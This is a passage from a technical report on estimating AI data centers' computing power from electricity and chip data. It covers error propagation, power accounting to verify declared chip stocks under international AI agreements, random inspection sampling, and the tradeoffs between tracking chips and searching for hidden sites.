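k = exp(√((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)²))

Epoch AI combines its errors by simulation instead. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, repeats this many times, and reports the median and the middle 90% of the results. Its estimate for Anthropic is a good check on the formula. The interval for IT power, 992 to 1,889 MW, corresponds to a factor of 1.38, and the interval for performance per watt, 747 to 1,019 H100e per megawatt, corresponds to a factor of 1.17. The formula combines these into a factor of 1.43, which matches Epoch AI's simulated interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e.

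When a site's power is estimated from satellite images of its cooling equipment, the power factor is about 1.54. The next table combines this factor with different amounts of knowledge about the chips.

| Knowledge of the chips | Factor for performance per watt | Combined factor for speed | Share of variance from the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type known exactly | 1.00 | 1.54 | 0% |
| Mix known as well as Anthropic's | 1.17 | 1.58 | 11% |
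| Anywhere from all A100s to all GB200s | 1.88 | 2.15 | 68% |

The last row treats the whole 3.6-fold range as a 90% interval, which is a rough approximation because a range with fixed limits has no tails. If the analyst knows the chip mix fairly well, learning it exactly would improve the estimate very little, and a better power figure would help far more. If the analyst knows nothing about the mix, identifying the chips would reduce the factor from 2.15 to 1.54, while even a perfect power figure would reduce it only to 1.88.

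Including the power error also brings the accuracy of the chip count and the computing speed closer together. For an unknown mix of chips from A100s to GB300s, the combined error factor for the chip count is 1.85. The 90% ranges are then 3.4-fold for the count and 4.6-fold for the speed, compared with 2.4-fold and 3.6-fold when only the mix is uncertain.

The errors are not always independent. An analyst who sees dense cooling equipment may conclude both that the site has a lot of power and that its chips are new. If the analyst overestimates the cooling, both errors raise the estimate of computing speed. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the combined factor in the last row from 2.15 to 2.53, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 1.75.

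When a company has stated its number of chips, Epoch AI calculates the site's IT power by multiplying that number by IT watts per chip. Dividing the result by the same watts per chip returns the company's number, because any error in the watts cancels completely. An analyst who took the megawatts from the database and treated the power and the watts per chip as separate uncertainties would put a wide interval around a number the company had already disclosed.

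The formula also works poorly for lopsided errors, such as those in rack occupancy or in what a power figure covers. In these cases, a simulation with a realistic distribution for each input is better.

### Errors that many sites share

When researchers add up many sites to estimate a company's or a country's total, errors that are independent from site to site, such as a miscounted row of cooling units, tend to offset each other. A wrong assumption applied to every site shifts all the estimates in the same direction. For example, Epoch AI allows 14% for IT equipment outside the servers. If the right figure were 35%, the number of chips calculated from power would be 18% too high at every site, and so would the total.

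For n sites of equal size, the factor for the total is approximately

k = exp(√((ln k₁)² / n + (ln k₂)²))

Here k₁ is the factor for each site's own errors and k₂ the factor for the error they share. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. The results below use a factor of 1.54 for each site's power and 1.16 for the allowance, which Epoch AI puts between 0% and 35%.

| Number of sites | Sites' own errors only | With the shared error |
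|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 25 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.17 |

The shared error hardly matters at a single site, but with 25 sites it accounts for about three-quarters of the variance. Going from 25 sites to 100 therefore improves the estimate of the total very little. Research into the power needs of network and storage equipment would improve it more.

Averaging across real sites reduces the error even less than the table suggests. The sites differ in size, so a few very large ones dominate the total. The errors in their power estimates are also partly shared, because Epoch AI applies the same cooling model to every site, and an owner may run the same cooling equipment the same way at all its sites.

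Uncertainty about a chip's speed is another error shared across buildings, so surveying more of them would not resolve it. Epoch AI's sales data rate the Ascend 910B at 560 to 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.28 to 0.40 H100e, but its totals for Horinger imply only about 0.17 H100e per chip. The 600,000 910Bs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would provide about 102,000 H100e at the low value and 170,000 to 243,000 at the higher ones.

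Even for one company's chips, the range for the total depends on whether the errors in the estimates move together. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 are 0.96 to 1.59 million H100e of Nvidia GPUs and 3.08 to 4.54 million H100e of TPUs. Its interval for the total is 4.25 to 5.85 million, which treats the errors as independent. Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that this is a simplification. A mistake about Google's overall spending would push both figures the same way, and if the errors always moved together, the interval would be about 4.0 to 6.1 million. But Google may also buy fewer GPUs when it buys more TPUs. If the errors always moved in exactly opposite directions, the interval would be about 4.7 to 5.5 million.

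Errors shared by two sites matter less when comparing them. If the allowance for other IT equipment is wrong by the same factor at both sites, the error cancels out of the ratio of their speeds. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that one Nvidia site is twice as fast as another while being much less sure of the speed of either.

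## Checking a declared chip stock against power records

If states agree to limit their AI computing power, each will have to declare the chips it holds, and the others will want to check the figures. One way is to compare them with electricity use, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart call power accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The verifier predicts a data center's power draw from the types and numbers of chips its owner has declared, then compares the prediction with the actual draw.

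### Predicting a site's power

The calculation runs from chips to watts instead of from watts to chips:

P = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …

Here nᵢ is the declared number of chips of type i, wᵢ is the IT watts per chip and P is the predicted IT power. If the meter covers the whole site, the verifier has to multiply P by the PUE.

Suppose an owner declares 222,000 H100s and 300,000 GB200s at one site. The H100s need 323 MW and the GB200s need 627 MW, so the predicted draw is 950 MW. If the site's IT equipment draws 1,000 MW, 50 MW, or 5% of the total, is unaccounted for. The next table shows what that 50 MW could run.

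| Chip | Chips in 50 MW | Speed (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 54,000 | 17,000 |
| H100 | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| GB200 | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 14,000–22,000 | 123,000–195,000 |

The declared chips have a combined speed of about 981,000 H100e. The unexplained 5% of the power could therefore add 2% to the site's speed if it runs A100s, 6% if it runs GB200s, or 13–20% if it runs Rubins.

But a gap of 5% means little unless the verifier knows the site well. The prediction of 950 MW includes Epoch AI's allowance of 14% for IT equipment outside the servers. If the true overhead could be anywhere from 0% to 35%, the declared chips could need between 833 and 1,125 MW, so a reading of 1,000 MW would be consistent with the declaration.

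Using rated power adds an error in the other direction. The H100 servers in the cloud company's training jobs averaged at most 76% of their rating. If all the servers at this site did the same, the declared chips would draw about 720 MW, and a reading of 1,000 MW would leave 280 MW unexplained instead of 50 MW. A verifier who relies on data sheets can therefore overlook a large surplus.

The obvious remedy is to measure a few racks of each declared type under a known load and use those figures in place of the ratings. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar way to check what chips are doing, in which inspectors would record the chips' power draw while reviewing the code, then compare later readings with that baseline.

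They also say that power accounting is difficult at sites that mix older and newer AI chips, and at sites that mix AI chips with other computers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) could reduce the second problem, because states would avoid placing AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. Scher and colleagues concede that owners often put them together today and that separating them might cause more trouble than it saves.

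### When a site draws more than expected

The verifier should check how long a power surplus lasted before treating it as a sign of undeclared chips. According to the Uptime Institute, the newest AI servers can briefly exceed their rated power by more than 10%. A surplus of a few seconds is therefore no evidence of extra hardware, but these brief surges probably don't explain one that lasts for days.

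The meter reading may also include power use that the prediction leaves out. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and electrical losses would add 190 MW to the reading for a site with 950 MW of IT load. Ordinary servers and storage can account for some of the remaining difference if the owner did not have to declare them.

The register of chips may simply be out of date. The draft treaty would require states to update their registers at least every 90 days. Colossus 2 gained about 110,000 GB300s, or 244 MW, in roughly six months, and a site growing at that rate could add more than 100 MW between updates. The draft would also require 14 days' notice of every planned transfer of AI chips, so a verifier could add the announced deliveries to the predicted power draw before looking for a surplus.

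If none of these causes accounts for the extra power, the verifier has learned that the site contains a large load its owner has not explained, which may or may not be AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends a gradual response to such ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely. It would demand that the owner switch off the chips only in extreme cases, since a pause could be very expensive for an owner who has done nothing wrong.

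### When a site draws less than expected

A verifier who compares average power consumption with the declared chips' rated power should expect a shortfall at almost every site, because AI data centers average 60–80% of their capacity. Power caps can also cause a shortfall. GB200s at Meta's limit of 960 W need about 17% less IT power than GB200s at their full rating.

Broken chips also draw no power but may still be on the register. The draft treaty would count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed, because someone might repair it. An honest owner's register would therefore list more chips than the site can run.

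The worrying explanation for a verifier is that some declared chips are no longer at the site, because they could be running somewhere else. Power records are poor at detecting this. If 10% of a site's chips were missing, the drop in power would be smaller than the usual gap between average and full load, and idle servers would look much the same on the meter as missing ones.

The highest draw that the site sustains for several hours is more useful than the average. A verifier could also ask the owner to run every declared chip at full load for an hour. If the draw then reached the predicted level, idle chips would be enough to explain the shortfall. The test would interrupt the owner's work, so it would suit occasional checks better than routine monitoring.

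### When the power matches but the chips don't

Suppose the owner of a different site declares 108,000 A100s, and the site draws 100 MW of IT power. The predicted draw for those chips is also 100 MW, so the declaration passes. But 48,000 GB200s would draw the same power and have 3.6 times the computing speed (121,000 H100e instead of 34,000).

The power record looks the same whether the declaration was false from the start or the owner replaced the A100s after filing it, perhaps for innocent reasons.

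Growing sites have a milder version of the problem. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Google's Nebraska campus has about 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Scaling today's computing power in proportion to IT power would give only 332,000 H100e, a little over a third of the projected figure.

The projected increase is about 4,500 H100e per added megawatt, more than the highest figure for Rubin. Epoch AI must expect much more efficient TPUs, the replacement of older ones, or both.

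Counting the chips would expose some false declarations without identifying the chips. If an inspector counted 48,000 accelerators at the 100 MW site, the declaration of 108,000 A100s would be false. The count reveals this because a GB200 needs more than twice the power of an A100. Counting can't distinguish chips that need similar power, such as the GB300 and, on Nvidia's planning figure, the Rubin. A 100 MW site could hold about 45,000 GB300s, equivalent to 114,000 H100s (H100e), or about 44,000 Rubins, equivalent to 389,000. The two sites would match to within about 2% in chip count and power, but the one with Rubins would be 3.4 times as fast.

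### What a state should declare

The best unit for a declaration depends on what the agreement limits and what the other side can check. The next table describes one site in four ways. The site has 100 MW of IT power and holds 43,000 H100s and 17,000 GB300s. The verifier believes that all its chips are Nvidia models from the A100 to the GB300.

| Unit | Declaration | What power records can confirm | What they leave open |
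|---|---|---|---|
| Watts | 100 MW | The figure itself | Any speed from 34,000 to 121,000 H100e |
| Number of chips | 60,000 | That the number is possible (45,000 to 108,000) | Whether it is true; if so, the speed is 86,000 to 103,000 H100e |
| Number of each type | 43,000 H100s and 17,000 GB300s | That these chips would need about 100 MW | Every other mix that needs 100 MW |
| H100e | 86,000 | That the speed is possible (34,000 to 121,000) | The true speed and the types of chip |

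A declaration in watts is the easiest to confirm but gives the least information about computing power. It would suit an agreement that limited electricity, but most proposals limit something else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on AI, two of which would cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the higher cap refers to 8-bit operations, it equals about 50,500 H100e. A site would reach it with 149 MW of A100s, 42 MW of GB200s or as little as 13 MW of Rubins. An inspector who knows only that a site has 100 MW therefore can't tell whether it exceeds the cap.

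H100e is the natural unit for such a ceiling but a poor one for the declaration itself, because an inspector can't count H100 equivalents and the two sides could agree about the hardware but disagree about the conversion. The speed of the Ascend 910B, for example, is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

The number of chips of each type is the most useful declaration, because the verifier can calculate the other three figures from it and check it by looking at the chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes this approach. Each state's register would cover every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100e and list the location, type, quantity and connections of the AI chips, along with serial numbers where available. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kW of IT power, roughly as much as 20 American homes, so power records could help check the large entries in such a register but not the smallest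 ones.

### Inspecting a random sample

Physical inspection can settle the question of type, and the inspectors don't need to look at every chip. Scher and Thiergart propose that they visit declared data centers and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If a share q of the entries in the register is wrong, the probability that a sample of n entries includes at least one wrong one is

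1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry. For the same chance, the sample would need 299 entries if only 1% were wrong, and 29 if 10% were. These sample sizes hardly depend on the size of the site, so with 5% of entries wrong, 59 is enough for 10,000 chips or for 500,000.

Combining the sample with the power record gives a much tighter bound than either provides alone. Take the site with 108,000 declared A100s and a draw of 100 MW, and suppose that all 59 sampled entries turn out to be correct. The verifier can then be fairly confident that at least 95% of the entries are correct, because a clean sample would otherwise have been unlikely. Those A100s use at least 95 MW, which leaves at most 5 MW for anything else. If the remaining 5 MW ran GB200s, the total would be

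0.95 × 34,000 + 0.05 × 121,000 ≈ 38,000 H100e

Before the inspection, the site could have had up to 121,000 H100e. Afterward, its speed can exceed the declared 34,000 by only about 13%.

If the owner could get Rubins, the same 5 MW could power enough of them to bring the total to about 52,000 H100e. A sample of 299 would reduce this to about 38,000. The verifier therefore needs a larger sample as the best chips improve, even if the site and its declaration stay the same.

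The calculation assumes that inspectors choose entries at random from the whole register, that the owner can't predict the choice or change the hardware before they arrive, and that the inspectors can recognize each chip. An A100 and a GB200 should be easy to tell apart, since the A100 usually sits in an eight-GPU server and the GB200 in a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs. Two models that fit the same kind of server may be harder to distinguish. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers offer little protection against deliberate deception, and they discuss identifiers built into the chips.

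The sample also has to be spread across racks, because all the GPUs in a rack are normally the same type. Checking 59 chips in one rack gives little more information than checking one. Inspectors should choose each chip separately, which at a large site will usually mean visiting about 59 different racks.

Sampling from the register tests only the chips the owner has listed and can't find extra ones, so the 5 MW limit in the example still depends on an accurate power prediction. If the verifier can predict the site's power only to within 10%, another 10 MW could go unnoticed, enough for about 12,000 H100e of GB200s. That is twice as much as the wrong entries could contribute. Inspectors can reduce the amount that could go unnoticed by also picking random positions in the building and checking that the chips there appear on the register.

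For a whole country, the permitted error can be large in absolute terms. Five percent of a register of one million A100s is 50,000 entries. If those 50,000 chips were actually GB200s, the country would have about 111,000 H100e more than it declared, which is more than the estimated computing power of Huawei's entire Horinger campus. Taking a separate sample at each large site would avoid this problem but would require more visits.

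The number of visits seems manageable by the standards of arms control. Scher and colleagues point out that START I, the 1991 nuclear weapons treaty, involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and that international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

An inspection establishes which chips are at a site only on the day of the visit, so a later refit could make its result obsolete. Scher and Thiergart propose using cameras to watch the chips and having both sides monitor the entrances used for hardware. Replacing 108,000 A100s with GB200s would mean removing about 13,500 eight-GPU servers and bringing in roughly 660 racks, which would be hard to miss at a monitored entrance. With this monitoring, inspectors wouldn't have to repeat the full sample every few months.

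### From energy to operations

Some agreements would limit what states do with their chips, such as the number of operations in a training run. Power records might seem well suited to this, because every operation uses energy. Baker and colleagues describe the calculation. The verifier measures power over time and multiplies it by the chips' efficiency:

operations = average power × time × operations per joule

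A site that draws 100 MW for 30 days uses 72,000 MWh, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ joules. With that energy, A100s running at their rated peak would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, and GB200s at theirs would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶, or 3.6 times as many.

Even when the chip type is known, a harder problem remains, because the same chip does different amounts of arithmetic per joule on different work. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak speed. Its efficiency also depends on numerical precision, how much data it moves, its clock speed and its cooling. Baker and colleagues think a verifier who knows the type of work may be able to model all this fairly accurately. Without that knowledge, the verifier might get only a list of possible answers, with one number of operations for a certain kind of training and another for a certain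 kind of inference. The owner would then have to prove which item on the list matches what the chips did.

Accuracy also depends on where the meters are placed. A few standard meters can measure a whole data center, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by other processors, the network and cooling, and each subtraction adds error. Measuring each AI chip separately is more accurate but might require changes to the server design. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power measurements alone place only a weak limit on hidden computation, and that additional verification conditions can make the limit much tighter.

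Baker and colleagues explain that verifying a cap on the computing power a state owns requires only a declaration of ownership and evidence that the state has no large undeclared clusters, whatever the chips are used for. Power accounting fits this kind of rule much better than a rule about how chips are used, since a site's capacity depends only on its hardware.

### Whether to track chips or look for sites

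So far we have assumed that the verifier knows where the data centers are. To find undeclared ones, it could track every chip from the factory onward or search for buildings with the power and cooling that AI chips need.

Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for data centers. Their main argument is that small sites matter and are hard to find. Developers are learning to train a model across several distant data centers, so 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each might together do the work of one site with 100,000. Each site would need only about 6 MW, and less as chips become more efficient. They also argue that a search for data centers would include too many buildings. In 2024, non-AI computing accounted for more than 80% of data center power, and some of the buildings house secret government networks, where no state would want foreign inspectors. Chip supply is much easier to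 monitor because fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips.

Other researchers put more weight on power monitoring and satellite images, at least for large sites. Scher and colleagues rate both as very useful for one state checking another's clusters of 10,000 H100e or more. At 1,000 H100e, they rate satellite images as only somewhat useful and power monitoring as of no use, while they consider supply records very useful down to 16 H100e. They would therefore expect states to register the largest clusters on the first day of the agreement and the smallest in its second year.

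Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample therefore provides little evidence about sites of 5 or 8 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

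Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, so its roof looks ordinary.

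Electricity records become less useful at about the same size, because there are many more small data centers to check. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Other facilities, such as cryptocurrency mines, also draw a steady, heavy load. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

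### How the detection limit drifts

With each generation of chips, more computing power fits under the same detection limit in megawatts. The 10 MW in the next table is IT power. If it includes cooling, the speeds are lower by a factor of the PUE.

| Chip | Speed of a 10 MW site (H100e) | IT power for 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 3,400 | 29 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 6,900 | 14.5 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 12,100 | 8.3 MW |
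| Nvidia Rubin | 24,600–38,900 | 2.6–4.1 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 4,600–5,600 | 18–22 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e, a ratio between those of the H100 and the GB200. That ratio is already too low for some new sites. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* gives about 20,000 H100e on 16 MW for a site in New York State, or about 12,500 for every 10 MW. A site full of Rubins would need at most 4.1 MW for 10,000 H100e, which is below the size at which owners normally install large cooling towers. An agreement that relied on satellites to find every site above 10,000 H100e could therefore have worked with A100s but might fail with Rubins, even with equally good satellites.

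The limit has changed differently for different chips. A site using Huawei's chips would still need about 20 MW to reach 10,000 H100e, and the Ascend 950DT may need more power than the 910C for the same speed. Satellite detection should therefore remain effective for longer against a state that has to rely on such domestic chips than against one that can buy or smuggle Nvidia's latest.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centers under 100 MW are obscure and could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power. Ten 90 MW sites with GB200s would have about 1.1 million H100e, as much as Colossus 2. Each would be far above the 10 MW limit, so the main difficulty would be searching widely enough and identifying what the sites contain.

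Tracking chips could limit how much computing power a hidden site gets from a given amount of electricity. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, any hidden site can hold only chips made before tracking began. If tracking had started at the end of 2025, before Rubin was on sale, a hidden 10 MW site could have held no more than about 12,100 H100e of Nvidia chips, however efficient later generations became. Each year without tracking raises that limit, and it stays raised at least until the untracked chips wear out.

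But tracking chips from the factory misses those that have already shipped. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. They expect researchers could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s would need about 145 MW of IT power, which would be conspicuous in one building but much harder to find if the chips were spread across many small ones.

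The two approaches therefore depend on each other more than the debate over them suggests, and Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend using both. Searching for sites is most valuable when an agreement begins, because it is one of the few ways to find existing undeclared chips. Once the large sites are registered, tracking can keep new chips from reaching hidden sites, and power accounting can help show whether the declared sites have more chips than their owners declared.
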